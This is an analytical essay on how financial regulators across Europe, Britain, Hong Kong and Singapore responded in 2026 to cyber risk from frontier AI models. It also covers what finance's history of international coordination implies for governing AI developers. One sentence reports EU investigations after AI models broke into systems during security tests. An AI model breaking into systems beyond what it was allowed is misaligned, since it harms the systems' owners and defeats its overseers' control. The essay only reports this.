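Five systemically important banks, whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, attended the briefing, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. A private meeting is quick to arrange, but thousands of smaller banks had to learn about this one from the press. Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that American regulators still had no formal expectations on the subject by the end of May.

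In Hong Kong, the HKMA said on 20 April that it had contacted major banks and would soon introduce a new framework (Murdoch and Ngui (2026), in *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*). The framework would focus on how well banks respond to and recover from attacks, according to Starling Insights' *Asia-Pacific Regulators Respond to Mythos AI Cyber Risk* (2026). A week later, Singapore's banks were sharing intelligence through their association (Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026)).

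*MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reported that MAS had met the chief executives of major financial institutions by early May. On 5 May, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency also urged the boards of organisations that run critical systems to review their defences, and a minister told parliament that boards should not leave the matter to their IT teams.

In Britain, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury published the first detailed text by financial authorities in this group on 15 May, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models* (2026). They wrote that current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could do. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws faster, keep track of outside software and recover quickly. In a footnote on the FCA's page, they added that they did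 not intend to introduce new expectations.

Hong Kong's two regulators both issued circulars on 2 June. In *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), HKMA told banks to reassess their controls on the assumption that attacks would become faster and larger. It asked banks that had decided against keeping a secure third copy of their data to reconsider. Such a copy is useful when an attacker wants to destroy records rather than steal them.

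The SFC gave brokers and fund managers more detail, as it had in its 2024 circular on language models. According to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), the SFC wanted firms to assume that any user or device might be compromised, and to have a second person approve high-impact actions. It also wanted them to keep their list of technology current enough to decide, on the day a new flaw appears, which systems to protect first. The SFC generally expects large online brokers and crypto trading platforms to implement every measure in an appendix, but the measures are only illustrative for other firms.

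### Europe's warning and the ECB's deadline

The ESRB adopted its warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July. In June it had also raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe", according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). ESRB warnings are not binding, but the board's members include the central banks and supervisors that can act on them.

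The same day, the chair of the ECB's supervisory board wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises directly (Buch, 2026). The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with named responsibilities, resources and deadlines. The plans had to cover faster patching, better monitoring and checks on suppliers, as well as longer-term work such as replacing obsolete systems. To free up staff for this, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027.

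The Bank of England also reported on frontier AI on 7 July (PYMNTS's *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*). On 28 July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced a taskforce that had been meeting since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). Its other members are the three big local banks, the stock exchange and two companies that run payment and clearing services. The members will share experience, try out defensive AI tools and write guidance. On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities published the statement described below.

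Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, raised frontier AI with the G20 governments in a letter published on 31 August, *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026). He described cyber risk as the most immediate concern about frontier AI. His previous two letters had concentrated on the conflict in the Middle East and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026) says that he wanted firms to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning from empty machines. He also asked firms to prepare for several of them, or a supplier they share, to fail at once.

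Bailey saw a second danger in the stock market, where investors had borrowed heavily and AI companies and cloud providers had bought stakes in one another. A fall in AI shares could therefore spread even without an attack on a bank. Bailey wrote again on 12 October, before a G20 meeting in Bangkok, and again listed AI among the main risks, along with government bonds and private credit (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). The FSB published its more general practices for AI adoption three days later.

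Canada and Japan played a smaller part in these events. The Canadian text that the ECB recommended to its banks came from the government's cyber security centre, not the banking supervisor, OSFI. But OSFI's guideline on technology and cyber risk has been in force since January 2024, and Japan's FSA published cybersecurity guidelines for financial firms in October 2024, so banks in both countries already had instructions on patching and recovery when Mythos appeared. Both governments also received Bailey's letters as members of the G20.

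### Prevention, detection and management

The European Supervisory Authorities, the EU's three financial authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets, gave the fullest explanation of what firms might do. Their paper on information and communication technology (ICT) risks, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, published on 31 July 2026, groups its suggestions under three strategies.

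The authorities advise firms to prevent attacks by giving attackers fewer ways in. A firm needs a complete list of its systems, data and software components, including AI, and should rank them by importance and exposure. It should then remove what it doesn't need, limit access to the rest and install patches quickly, automatically where this is safe. The authorities also advise protecting source code, because a model can search leaked code for weaknesses.

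Detection is meant to catch attackers who get past a firm's defences. Many firms test those defences once a year, which leaves long gaps for attackers who work around the clock. The authorities want firms to move towards continuous scanning and monitoring, and to look for unusual behaviour as well as known patterns of attack.

They include recovery, backups, testing and the responsibility of the firm's leaders under management. They doubt that existing plans are enough, because those plans often assume that only one system fails at a time.

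Suppose someone finds a flaw in a free software library that a bank uses in its payment system and mobile app. A bank with a good inventory of its software knows within an hour that both are exposed, while a bank without one could take a day to find where it uses the library. If an attacker gets into the app before the bank patches it, monitoring may reveal that an account is reading thousands of customer records. If the attacker then damages the payment system, the bank needs a backup that the same flaw does not expose.

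The authorities based all this on the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA already requires financial firms to manage technology risk, test their systems, report serious incidents and control their suppliers, in proportion to their size and risk. The annex of suggested actions adds no requirements and is not a checklist, but ignoring it would be risky, as with the SFC's 2024 circular.

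The authorities also mention the AI Act's rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, but DORA is much more relevant to a bank deciding what to do about a cyberattack.

### Similar requests, different pressure

| Text | Weeks after 7 April | What the authorities asked of firms | How firm the request was |
|---|---|---|---|
| US briefing of bank chiefs | 0 | Take precautions against Mythos and similar models | Spoken, in private |
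| UK joint statement | 5 | Informed boards, faster patching, control of suppliers, recovery | Restates existing expectations |
| HKMA circular | 8 | Reassess controls, test recovery, consider a further backup | Builds on existing requirements |
| SFC circular | 8 | Detailed controls, an up-to-date list of technology, tested response plans | All appendix measures expected of some firms |
| ECB letter | 13 | Action plan on patching, monitoring, suppliers and old systems | Deadline of 31 October, then follow-up |
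| MAS and ABS taskforce | 16 | Nothing yet; guidance to come | Cooperation |
| ESAs' statement | 16 | Prevention, detection and management | Examples under a binding law |
| FSB chair's August letter | 21 | Ability to rebuild systems, resilient suppliers | None; addressed to governments |

Singapore acted sooner than the dates suggest, since MAS had met bank chiefs by early May. The dates also omit some of the ECB's work. It was telling banks in late May to speed up their fixes, and it gave a speech on the subject, *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), on 3 June. Still, the fastest authorities gave banks the least to work with. The Americans acted within hours but published no text, while the ECB took three months to produce something its supervisors could check.

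Authorities disagreed about how new the threat was. British authorities called frontier models a "step-change", and the ESRB saw a "paradigm shift". Tan Kiat How, the Singaporean minister who spoke in parliament, put Mythos on "a continuum rather than a step change". Buch took a middle position, writing that the risks were not entirely new but that AI greatly increased their speed and scale. The disagreement had little effect on the advice to patch quickly, know their systems and keep good backups, which security specialists had been giving banks long before Mythos.

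Few of the texts refer to foreign regulators. The HKMA cited only its own requirements and Hong Kong law, and the British authorities pointed firms to British bodies. MAS and ABS cited no one. None of these three texts mentions the EU AI Act.

The ECB is the exception, as Buch attached a list of 13 documents, including advice from British, Singaporean, Canadian and Australian cyber agencies and a statement by the agencies of the Five Eyes, an English-speaking intelligence alliance. Only the British joint statement carries the names of foreign financial regulators. Much of the similarity therefore probably came through the security agencies, whose advice banks and supervisors in many countries read.

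Coordination was much closer inside the EU. The ESRB mentioned the ECB's 31 October deadline in a warning dated 25 June, 12 days before the ECB sent its letter, so the two must have prepared their texts together. The European Supervisory Authorities then repeated some of Buch's sentences almost word for word, including one on the danger of leaving known weaknesses unresolved.

### Why agreement came quickly

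Regulators agreed on a response to frontier AI models within four months of Mythos, faster than they had agreed on ordinary uses of AI. The FSB took about two years to go from its first detailed warning on AI to an agreed list of practices, and Singapore took eight years to go from its first AI principles to its Guidelines.

The comparison makes the regulators look slightly better than they should, because they agreed on a response to a new threat, not on new rules. The existing rules had taken as long to develop as any others. The European Commission, for example, proposed DORA in 2020, more than four years before it began to apply. In 2026, the regulators could point to laws and manuals that already covered hacking and tell firms to follow them faster.

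Regulators can also agree more easily on cybersecurity than on lending or advice. They don't have to settle what counts as AI, because a patch closes a flaw whether a person or a model found it. Banks want to keep attackers out as much as their supervisors do, but they have less reason to worry about errors that hurt only rejected loan applicants.

The harm also crosses borders, which was one of the conditions that made bank capital rules spread. An attack on a shared cloud provider or payment network could stop banks in several countries. Bailey wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Financial centres are also unlikely to attract customers by offering weak security.

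Agreement was easy, however, because most authorities were restating duties that firms already had. Only the ECB set a deadline for each bank to submit a plan, and it has not yet published its comparison of the plans. How much the agreement matters will depend largely on how supervisors treat a bank whose plan is poor or late.

### Who could use the strongest models

Attackers and defenders both use a model like Mythos to search software for flaws, but defenders then repair them. Anthropic therefore gave a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work. Other firms benefited indirectly, because when the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, all its users get the patch. But a bank's own programs, some of them decades old, don't benefit unless the bank or its contractors can use a strong model too.

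Access to frontier models quickly became an issue between countries. On 5 May Tan told Singapore's parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did, according to Oh. The government was working with partners who had access. In July TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) reported that restrictions had left euro-area banks without access to certain versions of the most powerful tools. The HKMA's new task force aims to address "information asymmetry" caused by fast developments across jurisdictions, which sounds like the same complaint.

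The ESRB argued more directly that because the leading developers are outside the EU, the EU depends on them and is exposed to geopolitical risk. It called for the EU and its member states to have timely and proportionate access to the models, and warned that giving access to only some institutions or countries would fragment the single market in finance. The three European authorities repeated the ESRB's call for the EU to build more of its own capacity and "strategic autonomy" (A&O Shearman's *ESRB issues warning on systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models* (2026)).

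Supervisors have the strongest case for access to frontier models, because an authority that has never seen what a model can do will struggle to decide how fast a response must be or to design a realistic stress test. Britain was better placed than most countries because its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government.

For banks, the value of access to the strongest model depends on how long it stays ahead. Tan said that OpenAI's more widely available GPT-5.5 had comparable cyber skills, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months. If so, exclusion from Mythos was a temporary disadvantage. It could still be serious, because attackers gain most in the months before defenders have repaired old flaws, and it could recur with each new restricted model.

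Developers have a reason to limit access, since each additional user makes a leak or theft more likely. The ESRB listed leaks and theft among the ways criminals might obtain such models, but did not explain how to widen access without increasing that risk. It also had nothing to bargain with, because the AI Act sets conditions for models on the EU market but cannot make a company offer one there.

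### Banks with old weaknesses, developers out of reach

The regulators addressed the firms that might be attacked, many of which had weak cyber and IT controls. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's annual review in November found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92% of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. Buch had already told banks in July to fix weaknesses that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and in a 2024 stress test. A bank that couldn't fix those weaknesses in two years is unlikely to start fixing them quickly because of a new action plan.

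Small firms find defence harder to afford because much of its cost, such as a team that watches for intrusions at night, is about the same for a small bank as for a medium-sized one. The ESRB thought this could matter to everyone, because attackers may enter a connected system through its weakest firm. The European authorities stress proportionality throughout, which makes sense for most rules but does not solve this problem.

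Financial regulators have some power over the technology companies that banks share. Under DORA, the European authorities oversee critical suppliers, and in November 2025 they named the first 19, mostly cloud, data and IT companies. The authorities have since asked suppliers about their preparations for frontier AI, and will examine those preparations in 2027. The first list did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Singapore's taskforce also has no AI developers among its members.

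No bank supervisor could decide when a model like Mythos should be released, to whom, or after which tests. The ESRB acknowledged that defence by individual firms would not be enough and that AI providers had to take part. According to the Financial Stability Board, Bailey asked the G20's authorities to support safe release as well as deployment. Most of the financial regulators in the board's membership have no legal power to carry out that request.

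## What does the pattern imply for international coordination on frontier AI?

When the FSB (2026) published Bailey's request for the safe release of AI models, it said it was looking at what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". That mandate does not cover the companies that build the models. Still, financial regulators have coordinated their rules for fifty years without a treaty or a world regulator, and several proposals for governing frontier AI copy their methods.

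### Fifty years without a treaty

On 26 June 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne. Other banks had paid it German marks that day and expected dollars in return, but business in New York had barely begun, and they never received the dollars. The German decision caused losses in several countries. By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the G-10 had set up what is now the Basel Committee, as BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* recounts.

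The committee first settled who should supervise a bank's foreign branches. Its 1975 agreement, the Concordat, shared the job between the authorities of the bank's home country and those of the host country, so that no bank would escape supervision. The committee did not agree on a common capital minimum until 1988. Paul Volcker, then head of the Federal Reserve, had proposed one in 1984, but his proposal made no progress until the Fed reached an agreement with the Bank of England.

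Securities regulators needed evidence from one another. Suppose someone in Lima uses a broker in Zurich to trade on inside information. Peru's regulator can't order the Swiss broker to hand over its records, but Switzerland's can. Under a 2002 IOSCO agreement, regulators obtain such records for each other, and bank secrecy laws cannot block the exchange. IOSCO (2022) counted eight signatories in the first year and 129 twenty years later. Requests rose from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021.

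IOSCO put pressure on regulators that hadn't signed its agreement. A regulator has to sign to become a full member, and the law firm CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) describes a resolution to gradually reduce the influence of members that hadn't. A stricter agreement, launched in 2017, calls for stronger investigative powers and has spread more slowly. It had 27 signatories when Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined in May 2025, according to Mondo Visione's *Securities Commission Malaysia Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU For Greater CrossBorder Assistance* (2025).

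Regulators also inspect each other's rules. FSB members must undergo peer review, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. The Basel Committee reviewed every member's capital rules between 2012 and 2016, and many members brought their rules closer to the standard during the reviews. A critical report can embarrass a regulator, but it can also help one that has been trying to persuade its legislature.

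A jurisdiction can reward foreign firms by recognizing their home country's rules as equivalent to its own. If the European Commission declares another country's rules equivalent to the EU's, firms from that country can do certain kinds of business in the EU without meeting both sets of rules in full. Politics can affect these decisions. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a dispute over a wider treaty, although nobody had shown that Swiss trading rules had got worse.

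The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the harshest tool. Its reviewers check whether a country has laws against money laundering and whether those laws work in practice. FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere question customers from those countries more closely or drop them. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

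But listing works much better on small countries than on large ones. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist Russia despite Ukraine's requests over the following two years.

### The wait for Basel III

All of this depends on governments doing at home what their officials agreed abroad, and they are often late. The longest delay is in Basel III, the bank rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–09. The Basel Committee published the first part in 2010 and the last in 2017, with a deadline of January 2023. According to KPMG, Britain will apply the last part from January 2027 and its rules for banks' own market-risk models a year later. American regulators issued new proposals in March 2026, and the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise them on 1 December, according to testimony reported in EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve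 Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles, expects Basel III to take nearly 20 years from its start to full implementation. He found "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation" in recent years. Countries had done best on reforms agreed soon after the crisis, such as those for derivatives, perhaps because the damage was still fresh. The FSB says the next phase of the review will look for the causes of the slowdown.

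One country's delay can also lead to another's. The EU postponed its rules on banks' trading by a year so that the American delay would not put European banks at a disadvantage, as Banking Exchange's *EU Delays Key Part of Basel Reforms* reported. No international body could penalise either. The same could happen with frontier AI if, for example, European governments agreed to test models before release and American developers then launched theirs without waiting for the tests.

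### Grounds for optimism

Financial regulators' record on AI is the best reason to hope for international coordination on frontier AI. Supervisors in London, Toronto and Singapore asked banks for similar inventories and tests, although no law required the supervisors to do so. They also gave similar advice within months of Mythos appearing.

Having an existing forum helped the regulators. Less than two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, the FSB was collecting its members' assessments of the risk to share among regulators and central banks, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, already headed a committee for monitoring new risks. Nobody had to negotiate who would be invited or who would chair. A body for frontier AI would be most useful if governments set it up before they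 needed it.

Finance also shows that rival states can follow a common technical standard. China joined the Basel Committee and the FSB in 2009 and has applied the last part of Basel III since January 2024, ahead of Britain and the United States. China's largest banks wanted foreign counterparties to trust them, which gave Beijing its own reason to adopt the rules. Chinese AI companies that want foreign customers may come to need similar trust.

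Frontier AI is simpler to supervise than banking in one respect, because perhaps a dozen companies build the most capable models, while bank supervisors watch thousands of lenders. Anyone with the authority to inspect those companies could manage it.

### Who can stop a release?

Hardly any regulator has the authority over AI developers that bank supervisors have over banks. A bank needs a licence in each country where it takes deposits, and the supervisor that grants it can inspect the bank, remove its managers or close it. An AI developer in California can sell to customers in Brazil from a data centre in Virginia without a licence from either country. According to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, many countries still have no rules for deploying advanced models.

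The EU has gone furthest in law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document them and to publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must also test it for severe dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, and fine developers. The maximum fine is the same as for breaches of the high-risk duties.

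The Commission may soon test these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI after their models' break-ins during security tests. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts such tests out of the Commission's reach, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the EU cannot regulate an experimental model until the company sells it.

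The United States has informal control over the most important frontier AI companies. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) therefore describes this as a licensing system in practice.

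Unlike the criteria for a bank licence, those in the American AI testing framework are not visible to outsiders. In November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other countries cannot recognise American checks as equivalent to their own if they don't know what the checks are. China's security assessments for public AI services also police political content, so Western governments would be unlikely to accept them as equivalent.

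Government AI institutes are the closest thing frontier AI has to a network of supervisors. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Singapore, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members have jointly tested the same models, partly to learn why their results differ. But most institutes can only test what developers let them test, and China was not among the founding members.

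The two leading powers, the US and China, have been talking directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese side wanted AI to stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The two countries are roughly where bank supervisors were in 1975, with a way to contact each other but no common rules.

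Some of the relevant policy is also secret. Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their survey of AI rules because governments often do not publish rules in those areas, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. An official reviewing another country's AI rules would have the same problem. Bank capital rules, by contrast, are public, so a German official can check whether Canada has adopted them.

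### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes the most detailed scheme based on these precedents. States would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for regulating advanced AI and certify countries that meet them. It would not certify companies. Instead, each country's own regulator would license its developers, large training projects and big data centres.

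Member countries would enforce the scheme through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. To stay certified, a country might also have to write these bans into its own law.

That last condition is especially clever because a government that failed to punish a rule-breaker would risk losing its own certificate. Without such a rule, each government normally hopes another will act, since punishment also hurts the country that imposes it. But Trager and colleagues concede that if a key country left, others might follow until little of the arrangement remained.

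Aviation is their closest model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries oversee their airlines. American regulators run their own assessments against the same standards, and can ban a country's airlines from the US if its oversight falls short. Finance has a precedent too. In 1991 regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden fraud by spreading its business across countries so that no supervisor saw all of it. The next year the Basel Committee issued minimum standards that let a host country restrict foreign banks that were inadequately supervised at home.

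Leaving inspection to national regulators also protects secrets. A foreign inspector in an AI laboratory might learn how to build the model while checking whether it is safe, so governments would probably refuse to let one in. Small countries that lack the expertise could ask the international organisation to inspect companies for them.

The scheme has two serious weaknesses. First, it would be hard to enforce, because a border official can see which airline has landed but not whether programmers used a model trained in an uncertified country to help write a hospital's scheduling software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. Second, their ban would be far more expensive now than in 2023, because so many companies use AI.

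The other weakness is that they assumed the leading AI countries would set up licensing or something close to it. The American order of 2026 disclaims licensing, so the United States, which has most of the leading developers, would have no published regime to certify. Refusing it a certificate would mean cutting off American technology, which few countries could do without. Certification would therefore work mainly on smaller countries, as FATF's lists do. It could still be valuable if it stopped developers from moving their training to a country with no rules.

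A country also gets less protection by excluding a foreign model than by excluding a foreign bank. If Singapore refuses entry to a badly supervised bank, Singaporean depositors are safe from that bank's failure. If it refuses entry to a dangerous model, a criminal elsewhere can still use the model to attack a bank in Singapore. Protection against cyberattacks and similar harms depends on how well the developer's home country regulates it, and an importing country has little influence over that.

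Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller club of aligned countries could go first, as the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England did on capital. A club would be quicker to set up, and its members would trust each other with more information. If China stayed out, however, American developers could argue that the rules only helped their rivals.

### A stability board for AI

In their 2023 essay *The AI Power Paradox*, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, then the head of an AI company, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modeled on the FSB. The board would watch for dangers and coordinate responses. It would be easier to create than a certification system because it would need no power over anyone.

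The FSB has no binding powers, but when it recommends that banks hold more capital, its member finance ministries and supervisors can require them to do so. An AI board of today's institutes would make recommendations that most of its members couldn't carry out. Governments would need to send the officials who control AI releases. For the US, that would probably mean the Commerce Department, which has other priorities in its dealings with China.

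Others want to borrow the FSB's methods as well as its structure. After 2008, regulators made banks hold extra capital, tested whether they could survive a crisis and planned how to respond together. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes an equivalent for risks that build up inside several AI developers at once. It would set safety buffers for developers and create a system for passing warnings from those who find a danger to those who must defend against it. The paper offers this as a design to pilot and improve, and calls the financial and AI problems analogous "at least structurally".

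The reporting system looks easier to copy than the capital buffers. A bank can use the same capital to absorb losses from a bad mortgage or a fraud. A developer has no such reserve to draw on after someone has used its model to shut down a payment network. It can only leave a safety margin beforehand, for instance by holding back a model whose test results come close to a dangerous level, and the reliability of that margin depends on the accuracy of the tests.

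Banks' experience with their own risk models suggests how such tests might go wrong. In 1996 the Basel Committee began to let banks use their own models to calculate capital for market risks, and it later extended the idea to lending. At the peak of the financial crisis, many people stopped believing the results, and the committee's own analysis found a "worrying degree of variability" between banks. In 2017 the committee added a floor, so a bank's risk-weighted assets, the total used to calculate its capital, can now be no lower than 72.5% of what a standard formula gives.

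If the standard formula gives a bank risk-weighted assets of €100 billion and the bank's own models give €60 billion, the Basel III output floor raises the bank's figure to €72.5 billion. An 8% capital minimum then requires €5.8 billion instead of €4.8 billion. Frontier developers also choose and run many of their own safety tests, and have as much reason as banks to prefer reassuring results. An international standard could include an equivalent floor, such as a minimum level of security against theft however safe the developer thinks its model is. But it could not use a standard formula, because there is no agreed way to express a model's danger as a single number.

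### How far the comparison goes

| Feature of financial coordination | Position in frontier AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical officials who meet regularly | A network of institutes, founded without China | Largely |
| Sharing of confidential evidence | Governments could share incidents and software flaws, but rarely training methods | In part |
| National licences | Market powers in the EU, informal control in the US, filing of public services in China | Not yet |
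| Loss of market access as a penalty | Hurts small countries and companies that need foreign customers | In part |
| An agreed measure of safety | Nothing comparable to a capital ratio | No |
| Time to learn from each crisis | A model may be out of date before officials agree on a rule | No |

Licences are the most important tool in this table because the others depend on them. IOSCO's members can share a broker's records only because each can demand records from the brokers it licenses, and a peer reviewer needs a national regulator to review. The licensing gap is political, and a legislature could close it in a year, but legislation can't solve the scientific problem of agreeing on a measure of safety.

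Finance was a favourable case for coordination because the big banks wanted similar rules across their markets, most countries already had bank supervisors by 1974, and the two leading financial centres were allies. Its successes are therefore little guide to what would happen between the US and China, though its failures are a more serious warning. Even under these conditions, Basel III took nearly 20 years, so a comparable standard for frontier models would probably take too long to keep up with the technology, unless a disaster made governments hurry.

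The similarity of financial regulators' AI texts is an even weaker precedent, because those texts mostly restate existing duties of firms that use AI. They make it plausible that officials from many countries could agree within a year or two on what a developer should test and report, but they give no reason to expect any government to restrict its own leading developer because a foreign committee thought it should.

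An agreement to exchange information about incidents would be the easiest thing to copy from finance. IOSCO's agreement began with eight regulators and no common rulebook, and a similar one for AI could begin with the countries whose institutes already test models together. Each country would need the legal power to obtain records from developers, which most lack. IOSCO made such powers a condition of signing, and some countries changed their laws to qualify.
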